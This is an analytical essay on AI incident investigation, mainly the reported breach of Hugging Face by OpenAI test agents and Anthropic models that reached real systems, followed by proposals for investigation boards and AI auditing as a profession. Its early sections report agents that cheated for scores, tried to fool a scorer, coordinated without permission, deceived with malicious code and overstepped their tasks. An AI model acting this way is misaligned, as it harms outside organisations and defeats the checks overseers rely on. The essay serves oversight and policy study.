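On 30 July Anthropic published the results of a search through 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three cases, across six runs, in which Claude models had reached outside organisations' real systems, according to TechFeed, a Japanese aggregator. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after concluding that it had probably reached a real system. By 10 September Anthropic had asked METR to investigate.

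Anthropic disclosed further cases in October that it considered less serious. One of its models had used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI had already reported that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the SEC and Census Bureau websites. Transluce, an evaluation nonprofit, had recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI.

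Outsiders did much to reveal these incidents. Hugging Face announced the July break-in, the Philadelphia police publicised the false tip, and Transluce spotted the failed attack. Anthropic's three July cases became known because the company searched its records and published what it found. A company that did not search, or whose victims did not notice anything, would have had nothing to disclose.

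### Six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face published its own technical account of the breach on 29 July. OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, a security company, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did this work with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods in unusual detail.

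| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after a major air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | OpenAI, which invited them | The NTSB |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions | The NTSB |
| Access to evidence | Records that OpenAI supplied, some of them on request | Subpoenas and control of the wreckage |
| Time | Six days on site, with a report four weeks after the agreement | Usually 12 to 24 months |
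| Resources | METR's own funds, plus about $400,000 of OpenAI's model credits | Public money, plus experts from the parties |
| Who can remove material from the report | OpenAI, if the information is not public | The parties can only comment |

The original plan was for two days on site. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's written reasoning and everything it did. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The investigators also received the contents of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI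 researchers.

To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. For a random sample, the usual rule of thumb is:

*margin of error ≈ 2 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)*

With a share of 95% and a sample of 100, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the investigators almost certainly had most of the record. The sample could not have included messages deleted from the board, so the test is less useful for ruling out that agents destroyed evidence. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they could not rule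 it out.

The investigators could not use the main model in the attack. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and restricted access to it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from giving the model a similar task to see whether it behaved the same way again.

### What the August reports concluded

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

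The investigators also corrected OpenAI's statement in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours of meeting on the message board. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Better protection for the answers would not have removed that motive.

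OpenAI's August account partly agrees. It still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answers. It names four causes:

- The agents cheated to get a better score.
- They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted each other's goals.

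The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that its models' behaviour was as much to blame for the breach as its security.

The agreed scope excluded questions about OpenAI's own conduct, so METR and Redwood could not assess how well its safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how it handled its own investigation or whether its planned fixes would be adequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that one type of safeguard, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was not part of their job. They did not see OpenAI's report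 before it came out.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe some of these instructions, which told the agents to use only one intended method and warned that any other would fail. Hugging Face had asked for the agents' records in July, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. Hugging Face, the victim, could have used those records to check OpenAI's account, much as the parties to an air-crash investigation check each other.

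### A suspect as research assistant

Three people could not have read all the evidence themselves. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments a model processes. If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading them all would take that person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

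The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to find patterns and pick out passages for them to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on it, and the rest on the unreleased model. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught some of these errors but expected others remained. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident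 that they would have noticed.

The Next Web reported that Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) treats the remark as a joke but makes the same criticism of the method. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that "unproven and currently flawed tools" were making up for far too little human time.

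Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk of a shared bias, but OpenAI might have refused to send its confidential records outside the company. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. Hugging Face had already used such models to reconstruct the attack on its systems. Even a weaker model could have rechecked a sample of the transcripts, and people could then have examined the cases where the two models disagreed.

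The credits created a different kind of conflict of interest from an audit fee because METR could not keep them as profit, but they did give OpenAI control over the pace of the work. OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute during the first visit to 400 million by the third. A less cooperative company could have kept the original limit, and the investigators would have covered much less of the evidence in the same six days.

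### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response.

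A footnote to the report is more worrying than the removals. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators have much less reason to worry about offending an airline, because airlines cannot refuse to be investigated.

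Anthropic's terms have varied too. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic gave up that veto in its October agreement with METR but kept a limited right to redact.

In November METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR said Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

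Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies could allow much more access. She points out that outsiders get to examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property. Her argument supports access more strongly than publication, because investigators can examine confidential information without publishing it. Publishing some details of the July attack could also help someone repeat it.

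### Rules for reporting incidents

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two, according to Fortune (2026). In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had taken over. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

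The EU can also demand evidence. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up on 1 June, can issue an alert about a model that poses a specific risk across the EU. An alert activates the Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The EU could use these powers to examine the questions that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation. However, the panel's main task is to identify risky models, and it has no standing team to send to the site of an incident.

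American officials have relied more on requests. After the July breach, two Democratic congressmen, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. In October, after Anthropic's further disclosures, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and fix the problems.

A duty to report lets the government learn that an incident happened, but someone still has to find out why. Two bills in Congress would create a permanent body to do that.

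| | Senator Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Edward Markey, Democrat | Morgan Luttrell, Republican, and Ritchie Torres, Democrat |
| Body | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with five members | National Cyber and AI Investigations Board |
| Position in government | Independent | Inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Evidence | Power to issue subpoenas | Rules on access to information |
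| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Special features | Public reports and a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses | Majority vote to open an investigation; no findings on civil or criminal liability |

Markey's board would be closer to the NTSB. According to ExecutiveGov, it could also examine weaknesses shared by a whole sector and failures of regulation. With subpoenas, it could have demanded the instructions that OpenAI left out and questioned the people who led the response on 5 July. But its remit is cybersecurity, particularly involving critical infrastructure. The board could probably investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is less clear whether it could investigate a false tip sent through an ordinary police web form.

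The ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties, which may improve its chances. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the bill could give CISA new powers to review major incidents. The board's position inside CISA is a weakness, because CISA helps to protect federal systems and the board might have to investigate an attack that the agency had failed to prevent. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation because of a similar conflict. CISA also belongs to the department that dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. A statute would make the new board harder to abolish, but its members would still need protection against dismissal.

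Luttrell and Torres introduced their bill on 18 November, less than seven weeks before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not become law by then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Besides legal powers, either board would need a rule requiring companies to preserve the models and records involved in an incident, as airlines must preserve wreckage. It would also need its own computing budget, or it would have to ask the company under investigation for credits, as METR did.

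### Learning and liability

Some official inquiries have a different purpose. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Because the FTC can take companies to court, the companies' lawyers have good reason to control what employees tell it, whereas a safety investigator needs those employees to speak freely.

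The unanswered question about late May shows why. OpenAI has said that one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and that the leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance. An investigator would want to ask members of that team whom they told, what those people replied, and whether anyone felt pressure to keep the tests running. An honest answer might be "I thought it was a harmless bug", but few people would say that if a court could later use it as evidence of negligence. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October has probably made its staff more cautious.

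Protection could also encourage companies to admit outside investigators. OpenAI invited METR without a legal duty to, extended the visit twice and shared a large amount of evidence. If the report had become the main exhibit in a lawsuit, the next company would probably have refused to admit any investigators.

The first argument against protection is that those harmed need evidence if they want compensation. Hugging Face, for example, had to contain the attack and rebuild parts of its systems. Confidential reports can also keep outsiders from seeing when the same developer has had five similar accidents. And a company may get credit for an "independent investigation" even if it excluded the most awkward questions.

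Aviation law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of court but leaves most of the underlying facts available to victims. This compromise would be harder to apply to AI because much of the evidence consists of internal records that developers regard as trade secrets, so the public file might contain very little. A new law that copied the protection without requiring a substantial factual record would mostly benefit the companies. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, reviews would not assign liability, but this is a weaker protection than the NTSB's unless the bill also stops courts from using the board's conclusions.

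Aviation also differs in that the FAA can ground an aircraft or suspend a pilot, while the NTSB does not assign blame. No American agency has comparable power over frontier models, so more of the pressure on developers has to come from lawsuits and the FTC. Congress could reasonably protect what witnesses tell a safety board, but protecting companies from lawsuits would be risky before some regulator can order them to stop.

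Reporting near misses is an easier place to start. With the kind of limited immunity that pilots get for reporting them, OpenAI's team could have reported in late May that agents were getting onto the internet, and other developers could then have checked their own tests. As with pilots, the immunity would not have covered an actual accident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

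## Under what conditions a profession forms, and how AI compares

Engineering and company auditing became full professions, but the other four occupations in this history did not. Boiler inspectors and security workers gained credentials, reactor operators gained licences and accredited courses, and crash investigators gained a strong public employer. The table compares all six with AI evaluators and auditors as of December 2026. Each interval starts at the failure listed in the same row.

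| Occupation | Failure | Time until each institution | People and written methods already there | Who pays | What creates demand | Access to evidence | Who can remove practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspectors | Brockton explosion, 1905 | State law, 2 years; national code, 10; common credential, 14 | Both | Insurers, states and boiler owners | State laws and insurance policies | Inspectors examine the boiler | Mainly their employers |
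| Engineers | St. Francis Dam, 1928; New London school, 1937 | California board, 1 year; Texas act, 71 days | Both | Clients and employers | State rules on who may submit plans | They draw the plans themselves | State boards |
| Crash investigators | Senator Cutting's crash, 1935 | Separate board, 3 years; NTSB, 32; full independence, 40 | People, with few technical tools | Taxpayers; companies lend experts | A duty in law to investigate | Subpoenas and control of the wreckage | Only their employer |
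| Reactor operators | Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, 9 months; first accredited courses, 4 years; federal training rule, 14 | Both | Utilities | Federal licensing and training rules | INPO visits plants, but utilities can hold back records | The NRC |
| Company auditors | Crash of 1929; Enron, 2001 | Compulsory audits, 4 to 5 years; PCAOB, under 1 year after Enron | Both | The audited company | Securities laws | The company's books | States, the SEC and the PCAOB |
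| Security workers | Morris worm, 1988; SolarWinds, 2020 | Response team, 12 days; CISSP, 6 years; review board, about 1 year | People, but no agreed methods | Employers, merchants and taxpayers | Employers' preferences and card contracts | Whatever the organisation agrees to show | ISC2 can withdraw a certificate, but the holder can keep working |
| AI evaluators and auditors | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | California's laws on auditors, 2 months; METR inside Anthropic, 3 months | Small teams, few agreed methods | Donors, developers and governments | Promises by developers; Illinois law from 2028 | By agreement with the developer | Nobody yet; California once its register opens |

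The interval between a failure and the response depends heavily on which failure you count from. Boiler inspectors got a common credential 14 years after Brockton, but 95 years after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour. Congress created the PCAOB within a year of Enron's bankruptcy, but 73 years after the crash of 1929. A short interval therefore shows that somebody acted quickly after one failure, often on a problem people had known about for decades.

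A written method counts as present if practitioners had an agreed text to work from, even a poor one. Auditors had standards before the McKesson fraud, but the standards did not require them to look at a client's stock. Security workers did not agree on a body of knowledge until 1992, four years after the Morris worm.

The AI row starts with the July break-in because the developers promised access after it. Work on the state laws began earlier. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law on 6 July, according to The Korea Times, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. California's legislators had been working on their bills since 2025.

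The law reserves certain tasks in engineering, auditing and reactor operation for people or firms with official approval, which a public body can withdraw. Security workers have had certificates since 1994 but no such law, and they can lose a certificate without necessarily having to leave the field.

In most rows, experienced people were also available before the accident. The NTSB hired its first staff from an existing bureau, and the first computer response team relied on university experts. Without such people, a law can create inspectors but give them no criteria for passing a boiler, as the steamboat law of 1838 did.

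### Do disasters create professions?

A profession can form without a disaster. Wyoming licensed engineers because of bad irrigation maps, and New York's accountants won a protected title in 1896 without a major fraud to cite as a reason. Aviation companies asked for regulation themselves, because passengers who feared crashes would not buy tickets. Brundage and colleagues note that industry leaders championed the 1926 Air Commerce Act because they believed the airplane "could not reach its full commercial potential" without federal safety standards.

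AI developers may have had a similar motive in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the audit law. But their support is weak evidence that they want a strict profession, since the law lets each developer choose its own auditor and its penalties are low for companies of their size.

Disasters are more strongly linked to rules that require outside checks. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a new medicine after a toxic one, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. The thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to a requirement that drugs also be shown to work. In California and Texas, disasters probably brought forward engineering laws that would have come anyway.

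A disaster is also not enough to create a profession. The SolarWinds attack led to a review board, but a single official dismissed all the members in 2025. Twenty-five years after the Morris worm, the National Research Council still thought computer security was too young a field to license its practitioners.

The failed licence for software engineers is a less direct counterexample, because no single disaster prompted it. Few people took the examination, probably because most employers did not need licensed staff. A disaster might have changed that, but only if it had led to laws or contracts requiring licensed engineers.

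The Malackowskis claim in The Korea Times that measurement comes first, then a profession, then a market that trusts the measurement. "The sequence never varies," they write.

Boilers are one of several exceptions. Texas licensed engineers for 55 years before it required an examination. The body now called ISC2 formed three years before it agreed on what its members should know. Crash investigators worked for three decades before a 1957 rule brought flight recorders into wide use.

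The Malackowskis' examples are also mixed. They credit the Chicago Board of Trade with turning grain into a standard product by defining grades and inspecting against them. This shows that measurement can create a market, but they do not describe any profession that formed between the measurement and the market. They also say the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built a profession around companies, although accountants had formed a national association in 1887.

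A weaker version of their claim is more plausible. A profession can start without good measurements, but it will have trouble disciplining its members without them. Gujarat's regulator could identify inaccurate auditors only after someone else repeated their readings. If two AI auditors disagree about whether a model is safe, there is no comparable test yet to show which of them did poor work.

### The accidents that led to nothing

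This history includes these six cases because a profession formed in each. They are a poor guide to how likely a profession is to form, because many other industries may have had the same advantages and never developed one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 industries each suffer a serious failure. Practitioners already have an association in 60 of them and none in the other 40. A profession then forms in five of the 60 and in one of the 40. Somebody who studied only the six successes would find an association in five of them and might conclude that an association almost guarantees a profession. The full figures give a different answer:

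*chance with an association = 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8%; chance without one = 1 ÷ 40 = 2.5%*

An association more than triples the chance that an industry forms a profession, but 55 industries that had an association still did not form one. Similarly, AI could share most features of the successful cases and still be unlikely to form a profession.

A fairer test would start with disasters and count what followed. Nobody seems to have done this for professions, but *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did something similar for national policies on natural disasters. Under a United Nations framework, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. For 85 countries, the study compared the change in these scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the floods, storms and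 other disasters each country suffered in the first period.

The researchers measured disasters by their number, deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to the country's own long-term average. Countries that had an unusually bad few years did not improve noticeably more than others, which is evidence against the idea that disasters drive reform. The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for national income and starting scores. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, so policy was improving in many places.

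Countries differed a great deal. Chile and Japan both suffered far more deaths than usual, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly moved. Disasters may therefore have mattered in some countries even though the average is near zero.

The study has other limits. Governments scored their own disaster preparations, and the researchers checked the scores in detail for only two countries, Chile and Swaziland. A disaster may also make a government judge its preparations more harshly, which would hide improvement. The follow-up period was short compared with the 32 years between Senator Cutting's crash and the creation of the NTSB. And a flood, unlike a boiler explosion, may leave no company to regulate. The study is good evidence against expecting reform to follow a disaster automatically, but weaker evidence about what happens after an industrial accident.

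Whether a disaster changes policy may depend partly on having organised experts ready to use it, as seismologists were in Birkland's *After Disaster*. Birkland gives no general rate at which disasters change policy, and such a rate would probably mean little because it would combine small oil spills with the worst nuclear accidents.

According to Reiners's *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (2007), Birkland's second book on the subject, published in 2006, separates policy change from learning. A government can pass a law without understanding what went wrong. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) gives an example of a reform that he thinks did harm.

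After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved FEMA, the federal emergency agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues that the attacks gave no reason for this move. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well, and the failures were mostly in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. The FBI and the CIA could do more to prevent an attack but stayed outside the department, while FEMA was politically weaker and could not resist the move.

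FEMA then lost its work on preparedness to another part of the department, and attention moved from floods and hurricanes to terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the federal response was widely seen as a failure, and Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA the next year. Birkland only partly blames the merger, because FEMA was already in decline before the attacks and a storm of that size might have overwhelmed any agency.

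After a serious AI incident, safety and governance work could go to whichever organisation has the most political support, even if others understand the problem better. For example, a cyberattack by AI agents might strengthen security agencies and leave nobody studying why the agents behaved as they did.

### What a licence costs

Licensing limits competition, so the public may pay more without getting better work. In 2015 the White House, the Treasury and the Labor Department reviewed American research on licensing. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve. Quality is harder to measure than price, which may explain part of the difference.

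Some licences have helped. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied American states and cities that began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Safe methods such as good hygiene were already known, so licensing could spread them. Similarly, in engineering, licensing worked best against people who ignored established knowledge.

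Higher prices from licensing would matter less for frontier AI audits than for haircuts. If licensing raised the price of a yearly audit from $2 million to $3 million, the extra $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

Restricting entry could do more damage. The field is small, and its practitioners are still inventing their methods. If a licence required five years' experience of auditing frontier developers, almost nobody could qualify. If it accepted any experienced accountant, large accounting firms could enter quickly, perhaps with little knowledge of models. Either rule would favour people already in a particular trade, which is what Larson's theory predicts.

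A state could reduce the problem by licensing organisations instead of individuals, since an organisation can combine different kinds of experience. It could also start with registration, as California has, and add tests of competence once the field agrees on what to test. In the meantime, though, lenient firms could establish themselves and then lobby against stricter rules.

### When governments do the auditing

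Governments can also employ auditors directly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to see when they do so. Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with only a few companies.

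The researchers scored these and other conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They used rough proxies where they had no direct measure, such as salaries for how rare auditors' skills are and the number of news articles for public concern.

| Regime | Average score | Who does the auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Mainly public bodies |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | Public bodies take part at every stage |
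| Company accounts | 1.43 | Mainly private auditors |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Private auditors, whom a public body checks |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Public bodies did little as of 2024 |

The range for AI is wide enough to support almost any arrangement. At the low end, AI looks only slightly more demanding than company accounts, and at the high end it exceeds nuclear cybersecurity. Which arrangement fits depends mostly on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

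One reason for the high end is that few companies build the most capable models. Stein and colleagues measured concentration with a standard index that adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. They assumed six AI companies, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5%:

*2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875*

This is higher than the 1,500 used for nuclear power. The shares are assumed, not measured, but there are so few companies that a public body could realistically visit every one, which no agency could do for every maker of radio devices.

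Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's internal workings or involve national security. Private auditors, under public supervision, would examine management and most security practices, and run tests that require only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

They estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this. American aviation has about 1,800 such staff, which they scaled to between 600 and 900 for an AI industry with yearly revenue of $25 billion. Scaling the 40 staff for nuclear cybersecurity the same way gave as many as 2,000. They acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs.

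Their study also describes what governments do without measuring whether it works. A public agency may audit an industry because of politics or history, and a different arrangement might have worked better.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for most of the work, with governments setting standards and punishing negligence. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists. They also worry that a government that regulates AI, buys it and uses it for national security would gain even more power if it alone decided which models were safe. The dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board supports this concern, because a single change of government ended its work.

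The two papers agree that private auditors need public supervision, and differ mainly over who should do the most sensitive tests. Stein and colleagues offer one way to reconcile the two positions. In aviation, medicine and several other fields, public bodies first learned from extensive access to companies' information, then wrote clearer standards and gradually left more auditing to private firms. A government that started with direct testing could later delegate it.

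But regulators can delegate too much. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which two of the new airliners crashed after regulators had relied heavily on Boeing's own certification. A regulator that delegates most of its tests needs to keep enough expertise to notice when the results are wrong.

### What is different about AI

AI changes faster than any of the older technologies. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that, within a year, OpenAI's ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret images and then to create them. They expect that standards written today will not be adequate in a year. Someone who started an engineering degree when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would only now be finishing it, and would still need years of supervised work to become licensed.

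A model can also become more dangerous without being changed if people build new software around it. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Tests of the model's text writing alone would have missed this use. The questions in fixed tests can also leak to developers. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a mathematics test for which OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers.

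One proposal would create a permanent board to keep revising how auditors work and to examine how companies develop models as well as the finished products. This could work with the law as the American boiler code does, where engineers revise the code and states adopt new editions. But boilers changed slowly enough for a state to keep an edition for years. An AI board would have to publish changes much faster, and legislators might hesitate to give legal force to rules they had not seen. A board that depended on developers for expertise could also write standards that suit those developers.

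Another problem is that there are few AI developers, so an auditor would depend heavily on each client. If there are six developers, an auditor that loses one loses a sixth of its possible market. Brundage and colleagues blame dependence on a few large clients for some of the worst failures in financial auditing. Hartford insured so many boilers that it could refuse a bad one without losing much business.

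With so few developers, there may not be enough auditing work to support a separate profession. If each of six developers hosted four teams as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, the total would be 144 people. By comparison, the NTSB has about 400 employees, and the United States had roughly 17,000 certified public accountants in the late 1930s. Frontier auditing might therefore remain a specialism within a larger occupation that could include people who audit hiring software or medical AI. Abbott would have expected an older profession, such as accounting, to try to absorb it.

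Most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and says the science of evaluating AI is still immature. It recommends using the industry's expertise while checking its safety claims independently.

It is difficult to keep auditors independent when the people who can supply the expertise also have an interest in the result. Long waiting periods between jobs would make auditors more independent, but they would also keep out people with recent knowledge. Airlines and manufacturers also have both expertise and an interest in the outcome of crash investigations, but the NTSB can compel them to produce evidence. Stein and colleagues add that private companies do not always share what they learn, citing oil companies'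 research on climate change. They want public bodies to have access to both what auditors learn and developers' own information.

Harm from AI can also cross borders more easily than harm from a boiler. A company could train a model in California, run it in an Irish data centre and damage a website in Germany. In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. AI has no equivalent rule, and it would be hard to say where an attack by hundreds of agents took place.

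Separate national standards would also cause problems. Manheim and colleagues point to medicines, where inconsistent rules have duplicated work and hurt poorer countries most. Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check compliance with international agreements, because rival governments are unlikely to give each other's officials deep access. But a government may distrust a foreign auditor almost as much as a foreign official. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms, whose work was much less sensitive than the design of a frontier model.

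AI systems already do part of the auditing. METR's investigators needed them to read the records of the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues propose using AI tools to monitor systems continuously and to summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. Both uses would let a small workforce cover much more, and companies might allow access they would otherwise refuse if auditors saw only summaries.

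The tools can also make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI reviewer misses 10% of deceptive records. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both would miss only 1% of the records. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, the share could stay close to 10%, however many copies the auditor adds. Auditors would need tools from different developers, or people who check a random sample themselves.

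Automation may also affect whether the occupation can become a profession. Wilensky thought that an occupation loses its claim to exclusive work when somebody can reduce its knowledge to a routine. AI tools could take over running standard tests and reading records, which is also how junior staff learn the job. People would still have to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. A licensing examination would have to assess that judgement, for example by giving candidates an AI-written analysis with serious errors and seeing whether they notice.
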